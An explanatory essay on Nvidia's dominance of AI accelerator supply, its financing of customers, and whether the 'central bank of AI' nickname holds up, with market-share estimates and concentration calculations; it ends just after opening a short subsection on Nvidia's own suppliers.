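# Nvidia's control of the AI chip supply and its comparison to a central bank

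## AI chips, Nvidia and what a central bank does

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips on which AI developers train and run their models. Since 2025 it has also put large sums into the companies that buy those chips by taking shares in them, lending to them and guaranteeing some of their debts. Many commentators therefore call Nvidia the central bank of AI. The comparison is hard to judge without knowing roughly how Nvidia works and how a central bank, which issues money, works.

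### From a design to a data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Few of these calculations depend on each other's results, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units can do many of them at once. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, short for graphics processing units, because it first sold them to draw images in video games.

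Nvidia designs chips but has no factories to make them. In the *Business* chapter of its February 2026 annual report, Nvidia names Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung as makers of its chips. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the finished products.

The B200 is a GPU from the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia launched in 2024. It has two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 800 square millimetres each, which is very large for a chip. TSMC prints the dies onto a silicon wafer twelve inches across. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print such fine circuits, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of how few firms operate at each step of the supply chain. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs about $17,000 and that about 60%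 of its dies work.

A GPU can process data only as fast as memory supplies it, so 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type built from stacked chips, sits right beside the dies. TSMC joins the dies and memory into one package with a process called CoWoS. If a package fails its test, nobody can recover the dies or the memory. Epoch AI allows for a failure rate of 5% to 35%.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of that cost to memory, $1,100 to packaging, roughly $1,000 to packages that fail, and $900 to the two dies. The dies, which Nvidia designs, are therefore among the cheaper parts to make. Reported selling prices run from $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a gross margin of around 80% on the chip. Nvidia's actual margin is probably lower, because it sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks whose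 other components carry lower margins, and the estimate leaves out research and software. Even so, materials account for little of the price, and buyers are mostly paying for the design, the software that comes with it and, presumably, getting a chip at all.

Training a large model takes many B200 chips. Contractors mount the chips in servers and the servers in racks. One liquid-cooled Blackwell rack design holds 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors. Network links then join the racks in a data centre so that up to hundreds of thousands of GPUs work as a single computer.

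Because all this takes time, Nvidia has to book its suppliers' capacity well ahead, sometimes with deposits or orders it cannot cancel. By November 2026 its supply commitments had reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

### Who buys the chips

Many of the firms that pay Nvidia do not use the chips themselves. Some are server makers and distributors that sell them on. Nvidia sorts the buyers of its data-centre products into two groups. Nvidia (2026) defines the first, "hyperscale", as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. The second, "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise", covers all other buyers.

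Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Of the data-centre revenue, $60.1 billion came from the hyperscale group and $47.5 billion from other buyers. Hyperscale sales had grown by about 71% in a year, while sales to other buyers had nearly tripled. In August Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that buyers outside the hyperscale group would make up about half of the data-centre business, as Fortune (2026) reported.

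The hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that those three, together with Meta and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate covers other makers' chips as well as Nvidia's. Several of these companies are Nvidia customers that also design their own accelerators, and Nvidia's annual report lists Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft among its competitors.

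Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators. Two of them, CoreWeave and Nebius, were among the first to receive Vera Rubin, the generation that follows Blackwell.

AI labs mostly rent their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an older Nvidia GPU), up from about 100,000 two years before.

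Governments have more recently begun seeking AI chips too, because they want computing capacity in their own countries. Nvidia (2026) announced several projects with its August results, including a national AI infrastructure for Japan in partnership with the Japanese government and industry.

A lab's demand for computing can therefore pass through a cloud company, its lenders and a server maker before Nvidia receives an order. The cloud company pays for the chips near the start but collects rent on them over years, so it needs money to cover the gap. Hyperscalers can use profits from their other businesses, while a young neocloud has to borrow. Nvidia's loans and guarantees matter most to buyers that must borrow.

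### How Nvidia came to lead

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993, and the company made its name in graphics for computer games. In 2006 it introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers use a GPU for calculations other than graphics. The market for AI chips that later made Nvidia rich barely existed then, but scientists running large calculations, such as simulations of molecules or weather, had an obvious use for CUDA.

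Developers' reliance on Nvidia's chips and software began to form around 2012. That year AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won the ImageNet competition for recognising the contents of photographs. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to the first use of GPUs for training. Researchers who wanted to repeat AlexNet's result bought the same chips and wrote their code in CUDA, and so did the people who built on that code. By Nvidia's count, more than 7.5 million developers now use CUDA and its other tools, and over half of its engineers work on software. A rival chipmaker has to make chips that run this code or give developers a reason to rewrite it.

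Models then became too large to train on a single chip. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they constantly exchange intermediate results, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, and could then sell the links between chips as well as the chips themselves. This is a large part of why buyers today order racks or whole data-centre systems from Nvidia, and rarely individual GPUs.

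Nvidia was the one company with the chips, software and network ready to sell when demand rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nvidia reported $22.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to April 2024. Two and a half years later, its quarterly data-centre revenue was nearly five times as high.

### What a central bank does

Commercial banks, rather than central banks, create most money. When a commercial bank lends someone £10,000, it adds £10,000 to that person's account, and the new deposit is new money. Deposits made up 97% of the money the British public held at the end of 2013, according to *Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England introduction (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014).

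However, a deposit is only a bank's promise to pay base money, which consists of cash and reserves. Reserves are the balances that banks hold at the central bank and use to pay one another. Only the central bank can issue base money, and its other monetary powers depend on that monopoly.

A central bank's everyday job is to set the price of short-term credit. Many central banks pay interest on reserves. A bank has no reason to lend to another bank overnight for less than it earns on its reserves, so when the central bank changes that rate, the overnight rate follows and other interest rates tend to move too. When credit costs more, banks make fewer new loans and so create fewer new deposits. This is why *Money Creation in the Modern Economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014) can say both that commercial banks create most money and that the amount ultimately depends on the central bank.

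A central bank also lends in a panic. Keister and McAndrews (2009) give an example with two banks in *Why Are Banks Holding So Many Excess Reserves?*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Each bank has taken in $100 of deposits and holds the required $10 of reserves. Bank B has found more good borrowers than Bank A, so it has borrowed $40 from Bank A and lent out $130. When a panic starts, Bank A wants its $40 back. If nobody else will lend to Bank B, it has to cut its own lending by $40, and the households and firms that owed the money then have to find cash quickly.

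Suppose the central bank lends Bank B the $40 instead. It adds $40 to Bank B's reserve account, and Bank B uses the money to pay Bank A.

| | Before the loan | After Bank B has repaid Bank A |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A's reserves | $10 | $50 |
| Bank B's reserves | $10 | $10 |
| Total reserves | $20 | $60 |
| Bank B's debt to Bank A | $40 | $0 |
| Bank B's debt to the central bank | $0 | $40 |
| Bank B's loans to its customers | $130 | $130 |

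Total reserves grew by the amount of the loan, because the central bank did not have to collect the $40 from anyone first. Keister and McAndrews show that reserves would grow by just as much if the central bank lent to an ordinary firm or bought assets. American banks' reserves grew from roughly $45 billion in mid-September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, to more than $900 billion by January 2009.

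A central bank can create only its own currency, though it cannot run out of it. Creating reserves also pushes short-term interest rates down unless the bank pays interest on them or sells bonds to drain them.

Nvidia can run out of money. If it lends a customer $40, the money moves from Nvidia's bank account to the customer's, and total reserves don't change. On 26 July 2026 Nvidia had $320.3 billion of assets, but only $22.4 billion of that was cash. To get more, it has to earn it, sell something or borrow, and its long-term debt had already risen from $7.5 billion to $32.4 billion in six months. Much of the rest of its assets consisted of unsold stock, customers' unpaid bills and shares in other companies, all of which would probably lose value in an AI slump, just when customers most needed help. The nearest thing Nvidia has to reserves is its chips, and each extra chip needs a wafer,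 memory and a place on a packaging line.

In an emergency, a lender of last resort is supposed to fund sound borrowers whom nobody else will fund, and it can hardly tell which are sound without examining their finances. Central banks therefore also supervise banks or work closely with the agencies that do. The Bank of England supervises British banks itself, while the Federal Reserve shares the work with other American agencies.

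A central bank also has a public mandate. One of the Bank of England's objectives is to safeguard the value of the currency. The government sets the inflation target, and a committee at the Bank then chooses the interest rate without needing approval from ministers or shareholders. This independence is partial, because Parliament granted it and could take it back.

### Banks, central banks and firms that others depend on

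The comparison with Nvidia often runs together three kinds of institution.

A commercial bank also creates money, as deposits, and does so for profit. But it cannot create the reserves it needs to settle payments. If too many depositors withdraw at once, it runs short even when its loans are good, which is why it needs supervisors and the backing of a central bank. Nvidia makes loans, but it takes no deposits and lends money that already exists.

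A systemically important firm is one so connected to others that its failure would damage the whole system. It doesn't have to lend or have any power to create money, so a supplier can qualify just because others depend on its products. Akimitsu reviews research on how trouble spreads along supply chains, including work by Barrot and Sauvagnat on natural disasters. They found that when a disaster hit a supplier, its customers also suffered large losses, especially where the input was specific and hard to replace. An AI accelerator that runs a decade's worth of CUDA code looks like that kind of input.

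The difference between a central bank and a systemically important firm matters most in a crisis, when others turn to the central bank for rescue but the firm may need rescuing itself. Calling Nvidia the central bank of AI could mean that it can save its customers, or that its failure could make them fail too.

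## What people mean when they call Nvidia a central bank

Writers who call Nvidia a central bank may mean that it is a rescuer, that it is a danger, or one of several other things. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### How the nickname spread

On 22 September 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in it as it built data centres full of Nvidia systems. The next day *How Nvidia Became the Banker of Artificial Intelligence* (Investing.com, 2025) called Nvidia the central banker of the AI economy, partly because its support would lower OpenAI's borrowing costs. The article said that AI start-ups typically paid 12% to 15% interest on loans, compared with 6% to 9% for loans backed by Microsoft. It also cited an estimate by NewStreet Research that each $10 billion from Nvidia would let OpenAI spend $35 billion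 on Nvidia hardware.

The Information, a technology news site, followed with *How Jensen Huang is Using Nvidia Cash to Rule the AI Economy*, in which Anissa Gardizy and her co-authors wrote that Nvidia's money was buying it influence, protection from threats and many chip sales. Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager, lists several early uses of the central-bank phrase in Acadian Asset Management's *Don’t be a central bank*, from November 2026, including one by the Financial Times on 10 October 2025.

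The phrase became common in August 2026. On 10 August Huang announced partnerships with six Wall Street firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for data centres that use Nvidia's chips. On 19 August the French newspaper Le Figaro described Nvidia as a guarantor, lender and investor that was becoming a central bank. 金融界's *担保方、贷款方和投资者，英伟达正在成为人工智能的中央银行* (2026) summarises the story in Chinese. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Nvidia is the engine of the AI revolution* (2026) followed on 25 August, the New York Times a day later and the Economist on 5 September.

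The Wall Street Journal called Nvidia a central bank in a headline on 19 November, when Huang had already resigned and investors were wondering whether the money would keep coming. In *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy*, Uberti, Mollica and Galkina (2026) counted at least 293 Nvidia deals since 2023 and wrote that much of the AI industry now depended on the company's generosity.

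### Chips as a currency

The most literal version of the comparison treats chips as money. The Washington Examiner article compares Nvidia's influence over AI with the Federal Reserve's influence over monetary policy, and calls computing capacity "the currency of the revolution". Le Figaro, as summarized by 金融界, is more careful, saying that Nvidia issues no money but has a near-monopoly on the chips at the core of AI infrastructure.

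The comparison is more plausible if it means that everyone in the industry needs one scarce product and mostly has to get it from one company. Calling GPUs a "currency" is an overstatement, because nobody uses them to pay wages or taxes. Even the more plausible comparison is limited, because a central bank can create reserves at will and Nvidia's chip production depends on its supplies. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, Colette Kress said that Nvidia expected to grow by roughly 70% in its next financial year, and that customers' forecasts pointed to faster growth but Nvidia could not get enough supplies to achieve it.

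### Kedrosky's three functions

Paul Kedrosky, who writes about risk and markets, gives the most developed version of the comparison. In *Four Post-Noise Notes on Huang's Return* (2026), he complains that people have viewed Nvidia's role "too narrowly and figuratively". He lists three things Nvidia has done as a central bank and argues that Huang's absence put all of them at risk.

**Stimulus.** Governments stimulate an economy by spending (fiscal policy) and central banks by making credit cheaper (monetary policy). Kedrosky argues that Nvidia does both through its investments, its buy-now-pay-later programmes and its circular financing, the critics' name for deals in which a seller's money returns to it as orders. He likens the combination to a central bank "wedded to Congress". Axios' *Nvidia almighty* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which profits from chips fund further demand for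 chips.

Most of Kedrosky's examples are closer to fiscal policy, since Nvidia is spending money it has already earned. Guarantees are closer to monetary policy because they make other people's loans cheaper. It is also unclear how much demand this support adds. Kress expected the AI labs that Nvidia supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business the following year. She also said that Nvidia had given longer payment terms to certain customers with investment-grade credit ratings, who could presumably have borrowed elsewhere. And if Nvidia already sells every chip it can get made, helping one lab buy more mostly leaves fewer for others. The support could still raise prices or persuade suppliers to build more factories, but it can't do much to increase the number of chips sold this year.

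A central bank with a **currency peg** promises to hold its currency at a set exchange rate. In Kedrosky's comparison, the equivalent is a floor under GPU prices. When a neocloud borrows to buy chips, the lender usually takes the chips as collateral. If the chips lose value faster than the neocloud repays the loan, the lender can no longer recover its money by selling them. Nvidia has talked about backing the chips' value with its own balance sheet, which Kedrosky thinks makes such loans more credible. Huang offered lenders a similar assurance in an August interview with CNBC (2026): "There will always be a customer for that computing platform."

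The floor is only partial, however. *黃仁勳澄清5000億美元融資計劃 輝達信用風險指標回落*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, explains Nvidia's residual-value guarantee, a promise about what used chips will be worth. Nvidia would cover at most 25% of the agreed value, which makes the guarantee closer to capped insurance than to a peg. If the agreed value is $100 million and the lender can sell the chips for only $60 million, Nvidia pays up to $25 million and the lender loses at least $15 million.

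Nvidia also keeps making its old chips less attractive. Kress said the new Vera Rubin generation does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the best Blackwell systems. Older chips can still be in demand, though. Waldemar Szlezak of the investment firm KKR told CNBC that Nvidia's A100s, then about six years old, still had high utilisation and good prices. KKR is one of the six firms in the financing plan, so it has an interest in people believing this.

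The peg is still a better comparison for Nvidia than the lender of last resort. To stop its currency from falling, a central bank has to spend foreign reserves, which it cannot create, and pegs sometimes break when reserves run low. Nvidia is similarly limited by its balance sheet, because it cannot create the money it spends.

Nvidia has been compared to a dovish central bank, one that leans towards low interest rates and easy credit. A believable promise of easy credit helps share prices today because they reflect what investors expect. Kedrosky writes that Huang made that promise "consistently and convincingly", and that a successor would have been less likely to. Statements by Nvidia's leaders fit this account. In August Huang said his only regret about investing in AI labs was that he "didn’t invest more and sooner", SiliconANGLE reported. In November Kress, then interim chief executive,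 said the company had "a lot of work to understand if those are the right types of investments", according to Uberti and colleagues. Nvidia's promise apparently depended on Huang, whereas a central bank's is supposed to outlast its governor.

There is some evidence that Huang's words move markets, though it doesn't clearly support Kedrosky. After the $500 billion plan worried Nvidia's creditors, Huang wrote online that Nvidia would support no more than 25% of each project and would decide case by case. The annual price of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years fell at one point by 0.05 percentage points to 0.72%, or about $72,000 a year for every $10 million of debt, according to 信報. The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market* attributes the fall to Huang's clarification. The move was small and concerned Nvidia's own debt, whereas a central bank's statements move everyone's borrowing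 costs. Huang also reassured creditors by promising to limit Nvidia's support, while a central bank normally calms a panic by promising to do more.

### If Nvidia fails

Other writers use the nickname as a warning. The Economist, in a passage that Acadian Asset Management quotes, told Nvidia's investors that the more of the boom they finance, "the more of any bust they will have to bear". Le Figaro worried that Nvidia's agreements with Wall Street make the system less circular but expose the wider economy if the market falls, because they move some of the risk from AI companies to ordinary finance.

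In *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen*, Hoffman (2026) compares Nvidia with AIG, the insurer that made risky mortgage debt look safe by guaranteeing it before the 2008 crisis. When OpenAI wanted to lease a data centre in Ohio and the landlord doubted its credit, Nvidia in effect co-signed the lease. Hoffman adds that such guarantees usually go fine. She also compares Nvidia with General Electric and General Motors, two manufacturers whose own lending arms nearly brought them down in 2008.

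The International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, have flagged this pattern of deals as a systemic risk, according to The Next Web. Federal Reserve officials discussed in July 2026 whether an AI setback could cause a broad fall in asset prices, according to a CNBC story relayed in Arabic by الاقتصادية's *بنك الذكاء الاصطناعي المركزي".. هل يهدد تعثر "إنفيديا" النظام المالي؟* (2026). In the same story, analysts and current and former officials doubt that 2008 will repeat itself. Nvidia could pose a systemic risk without resembling a central bank, as AIG did.

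### A monopolist, an investor or a worried seller

David Dayen, a journalist at the American Prospect, calls Nvidia a bank rather than a central bank. In *The Bank of Nvidia*, Dayen (2026) argues that Nvidia is using its new power "to monopolize and control" the AI industry, in ways that threaten the industry's finances and the world economy. He compares chip purchases to deposits that Nvidia lends against. The comparison is loose, because depositors can ask for their money back and chip buyers can't, so Nvidia faces no bank run. His more useful point is that a private lender with a monopoly has no public mandate and can choose its borrowers to protect that monopoly. Kress's statement that SoftBank's Ohio campus, where OpenAI will use the first capacity, will host Nvidia's computers exclusively fits this argument, but one exclusive site doesn't amount to control of the industry.

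The technology investor Gavin Baker, by contrast, thinks the guarantees help other companies compete with OpenAI and Anthropic and so spread AI among more firms, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达快成整个AI行业的“央行”了*, a Chinese summary of his remarks. That may be true of the smaller deals, but the Ohio site is for OpenAI itself, and Kress said Nvidia would also support the credit of a second leading lab, which she did not name.

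Huang replies that Nvidia is a very well-informed investor. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达要当“AI央行”？*, he denies taking blind risks and argues that Nvidia backs promising labs that cannot yet borrow cheaply, then earns a good return as their businesses grow. Nvidia probably knows more than most lenders, since it sees what everyone is ordering. However, its investments and its chip sales do well under the same conditions, and being well informed does not spread that risk. If Huang is right, customers should expect less help in a crisis, because an investor can walk away from a bad deal when a lender of last resort would have to step in.

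Kress made a narrower defence on the August call. "We're not making loans", she said of the deals with neoclouds, in which Nvidia promises to pay for part of a data centre's capacity and takes a share of the revenue. She said that independent investors judge each project on its merits. Fortune (2026) reports that Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley found the similar $500 billion plan reassuring because outsiders would supply most of the capital. But Kress also said that Nvidia's minimum revenue guarantee gives lenders the confidence to finance a project, so they are judging Nvidia's promise as well as the project.

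Ben Thompson thinks the guarantees are a sign of weakness. In *Nvidia's Risky Business*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, he calls them "in a certain sense, a price cut". Google and Amazon offer cheaper accelerators, and data-centre builders are short of capital, so Nvidia puts its profits at risk to make its chips easier to afford. Thompson's account fits the facts at least as well as Kedrosky's, without comparing Nvidia to a central bank. But it doesn't easily explain why a seller with more orders than chips would cut its price. Perhaps Nvidia is trying to secure customers' loyalty for when chips are plentiful.

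Lamont takes the comparison seriously and thinks it describes a mistake, because a private company with limited resources shouldn't try to do a central bank's job. He also jokes about a curse on any firm that people call "the central bank of" something. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which Morgan Stanley nicknamed the central bank of volatility, collapsed in 1998. A few examples prove little, since nobody counts the firms that had such a nickname and did fine. Lamont finds circular deals alarming only if they distort information about earnings. He worries more about a company that manages a whole industry from the top.

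In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that if Nvidia were a bank, "a lot of the executives would be removed". *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says if Nvidia was a bank* (Ma, 2026) places the remark in a dispute over chips that may have reached China, not over lending. But the remark does point to a difference in oversight that the nickname hides. Bank supervisors have power over bank managers, while Nvidia answers to no banking regulator, as Weiss Ratings' *Why Nvidia Is Becoming the Bank Behind the AI Boom* notes.

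### Claims that evidence can test

Commentary is good evidence of what people believe, and beliefs matter in credit markets. If lenders think that Nvidia will stand behind its customers, they may lend to those customers more cheaply even where Nvidia has promised nothing. But commentary cannot show that Nvidia would actually pay, or that its customers would have bought fewer chips without it. Nor do a dozen headlines amount to a dozen findings, because most of the writers were reacting to the same few announcements. The nickname contains five claims that other evidence could contradict:

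1. **Nvidia issues what everyone needs.** AI companies cannot get enough computing power without Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia decides who gets them. The claim fails if large buyers can switch to other accelerators at a similar cost.
2. **Nvidia stimulates demand.** Its money leads to chip purchases that would not otherwise happen. The claim fails if the same customers could have raised the money elsewhere, or if total sales depend only on supply.
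3. **Nvidia puts a floor under chip prices.** Lenders offer better terms on GPU-backed loans because of its guarantees. The claim fails if similar loans without a guarantee cost the same, or if used chips fall well below the guaranteed value and lenders bear most of the loss.
4. **Nvidia steers expectations.** What its leaders say or do changes the share prices and borrowing costs of other AI companies. The claim fails if only Nvidia's own prices move, or if the others move for unrelated reasons.
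5. **Nvidia's failure would hurt everyone.** Its collapse, or a sudden end to its support, would cause heavy losses well beyond its own shareholders. The claim fails if customers and lenders could replace its chips and its money quickly and cheaply.

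## Market figures: how much of the chip supply Nvidia controls

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator supply range from a little over 60% to about 86%. The higher figures probably measure its share of sales revenue. The lower one measures its share of computing power, which AI labs would have to replace if Nvidia stopped delivering.

### Where the 86% comes from

Akimitsu writes that a single firm, which can only be Nvidia, supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. He or she credits this number to a 2021 report on the semiconductor supply chain by Khan and colleagues, but a note under one of the paper's tables credits "analyst estimates" and describes the figures as 2025 market data. A 2021 report can't contain a 2025 market share, which leaves analysts whom the paper doesn't name as the only source given. The paper doesn't specify whether the 86% is a share of revenue, chips or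 computing power.

*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at "over 80%". This is weak support because it may rest on the same kind of analyst estimate. Both figures are most likely shares of revenue, the measure market analysts usually track.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures supply in computing power and covers five accelerator designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. By January 2026 their chips had a combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Nvidia had over 60% of the total, and Google and Amazon had most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the same data.

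This estimate is easier to check than the 86%, because Epoch AI publishes its method. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue and subtracts networking equipment, cloud services and software. This gives an estimate of spending on chips, which Epoch AI uses to work out how many Nvidia sold. The Nvidia figure is more reliable than the one for Google, which publishes no comparable revenue for its own chips. For Google, Epoch AI relied on industry analysis in its data on chip owners.

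### Why sales and computing power give different answers

Price explains much of the difference. Nvidia's gross margin, the part of its revenue left after the cost of making its products, is about 75%, so its prices are on average four times its production costs. Suppose Nvidia supplied 60 units of computing power at $4 each, and the other designers got 40 units for a quarter of that price, $1 each. Nvidia would then supply 60% of the computing power but receive $240 of the $280 spent, or 86%. This example shows that both estimates could be right, although its match with Akimitsu's figure is a coincidence, since rival chip companies also take a profit and Epoch AI's 60% is a minimum.

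Revenue figures can also leave out chips that a company designs for itself. When Google installs its own accelerators in its data centre, no customer buys them, so an analyst may count either what Google paid its suppliers or nothing.

Counting networking revenue as accelerator sales also inflates estimates of Nvidia's market share. In recent years, chips and closely related products have made up 80% to 85% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, with cables, switches and other networking parts making up the rest. If that ratio still holds, between $86 billion and $91 billion of the $107.6 billion for the October 2026 quarter came from computing products.

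Epoch AI converts each chip into H100 equivalents by how fast it can multiply 16-bit numbers. This leaves out memory, network links and software, which also affect how much useful work a chip does, so two data centres with the same rating may train a model at quite different speeds.

Nvidia's share of recent shipments could also differ from its share of installed chips. Epoch AI's 60% figure covers several years of sales, so it is closer to a share of installed chips, although some of those chips may still be waiting for a building or a power connection. Computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, 100 units of capacity a year ago would be 330 now, so about 70% of today's capacity was added in the past year.

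Suppose Nvidia supplied 75 of the original 100 units and now has 198 of today's 330, or 60%. It then supplied 123 of the 230 new units, or 53%. Even with that steep decline from 75%, its share of new units would be only seven percentage points below its share of all units. If its share had stayed steady, the two would be equal. Nvidia's share of recent shipments is therefore probably not far from 60%, though a decline would appear there first.

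### The concentration index

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. American merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 version.

Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators because the paper has only the leading firm's share, but that share is enough to set limits on the index. An 86% share contributes 86², or 7,396. A single rival with the other 14% would add 196, so the index must lie between 7,396 and 7,592. With a 60% share, Nvidia alone contributes 3,600 and the index cannot exceed 5,200.

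| Estimate | Nvidia's share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu, probably sales | about 86% | about 7,396 |
| MUFG, probably sales | over 80% | over 6,400 |
| Epoch AI, computing power | over 60% | over 3,600 |

The market is highly concentrated on any of these estimates. Nvidia's share alone would keep the index above the threshold until it fell to about 42%. Still, index values of 3,600 and 7,396 describe rather different markets. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated. That number is about 1.3 if Nvidia's share is 86%, and between 1.9 and 2.8 if it is 60%.

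A high index doesn't prove that a firm has power over its customers. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can also rise because efficient firms win business, and that a figure means little if it covers the wrong market. For accelerators, it is hard to decide whether the market should include chips that a company makes for itself. Google can use its own chips instead of Nvidia's, but a neocloud can use them only if Google is willing to supply them.

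### Chips that compete with Nvidia's

Google designs its accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with Broadcom, a chip company that also helps other firms turn their designs into finished chips. Epoch AI earlier estimated that Google's TPUs had the computing power of at least 600,000 H100s. Together with its Nvidia chips, they probably gave Google more AI computing power than any other company, according to The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power*.

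TPUs became more of a threat to Nvidia once other labs could use them in large numbers. In October 2025 Anthropic announced it would use up to one million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. The same month, Amazon said it was running nearly 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips in a system built for Anthropic. Anthropic also uses Nvidia's GPUs, so it can move at least some of its work between three kinds of chip.

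OpenAI has also looked for alternatives. In October 2025 it announced a plan with Broadcom to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators between late 2026 and the end of 2029. For comparison, The Decoder reports that all the chips in Epoch AI's January count needed just over 10 gigawatts. OpenAI also agreed to install 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. These were plans, and chips due as late as 2029 would not ease a lab's current shortage.

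AMD is Nvidia's most direct competitor because it sells GPUs to anyone, so buyers don't have to design a chip or rent from a rival cloud. But its share of computing power is small. Google and Amazon account for most of the computing power that doesn't come from Nvidia, and AMD and Huawei share the rest.

Huawei sells its Ascend accelerators mainly in China. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no sales of data-centre computing products there, largely because of trade restrictions. Nvidia's worldwide share therefore averages two very different markets. Its share of new sales may be close to zero in China and is probably higher elsewhere than the worldwide figure.

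The claim that AI companies cannot do without Nvidia would fail if large buyers could switch at a similar cost, and a few of the largest evidently can for part of their work. Google and Amazon have spent years designing chips and adapting software to them. A smaller cloud company or a government that has only CUDA code and wants its machines next year has far fewer choices. Even the companies that can switch still buy from Nvidia. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Google Cloud and Microsoft were among the first to run Vera Rubin racks.

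### What Nvidia earns and from whom

Nvidia's accounts are firmer evidence of its position than any estimate of market share. Its revenue was $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025 and $115.8 billion a year later. Its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% over the same period, Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026. For every $100 of sales in the latest quarter, Nvidia spent about $25 making its products and $8 on research and other operating costs, leaving $67 of operating profit.

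A seller with close competitors usually has to cut prices to double its sales in a year. Nvidia doubled its sales without cutting prices enough to show in its margin. Part of the reason is probably that rival chips were also in short supply at the time. Nvidia could charge four times its production costs and still sell everything.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the following quarter. At the midpoint, that would reduce gross profit by about $4.3 billion on its forecast revenue of $130 billion. Blackwood names memory costs and the growing complexity of Nvidia's systems as open questions for investors. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, links rising costs to a new pricing strategy for the next financial year, so customers may pay for part of the increase.

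The forecast quarter also has 14 weeks instead of 13, so $130 billion in sales would mean that weekly sales grow by only about 4%, after 20% growth in the quarter before. Nvidia would see such a slowdown if its suppliers couldn't keep up with demand, but companies tend to forecast cautiously, so the forecast alone doesn't show whether supply is limiting sales.

A few buyers account for much of Nvidia's revenue. In the quarter to July 2026, one direct customer provided 16%, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). Over the half-year, three direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13%, or 44% together. In the July quarter a year earlier, two unnamed customers provided 39% of revenue, Fortune (2025) reported.

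These percentages are less informative about demand than they seem, because NVIDIA's *Segment Information* counts any firm that buys directly from Nvidia as a direct customer, including firms that resell the chips. A customer with 16% of revenue could be one cloud company or a manufacturer that assembles racks for five cloud companies.

Nvidia's revenue split between hyperscale and other buyers better shows who wants the chips. According to Nvidia's quarterly table, the hyperscale group provided 69% of data-centre revenue in the October 2025 quarter and 56% a year later. Its share of the chips is probably higher than its share of revenue, because hyperscalers pay less per chip than the average customer, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners.

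The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* argues that Huang had good reason to develop new customers by investing in neoclouds and AI firms, because some of the largest buyers may cut back. The change in the sales split fits that explanation, and it also means a larger share of Nvidia's sales now depends on customers who need outside money.

### Nvidia's own suppliers

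Nvidia looks weaker as a buyer. On the same index, Akimitsu finds that several of the markets Nvidia depends on for supplies are about as concentrated as its own, or more so.

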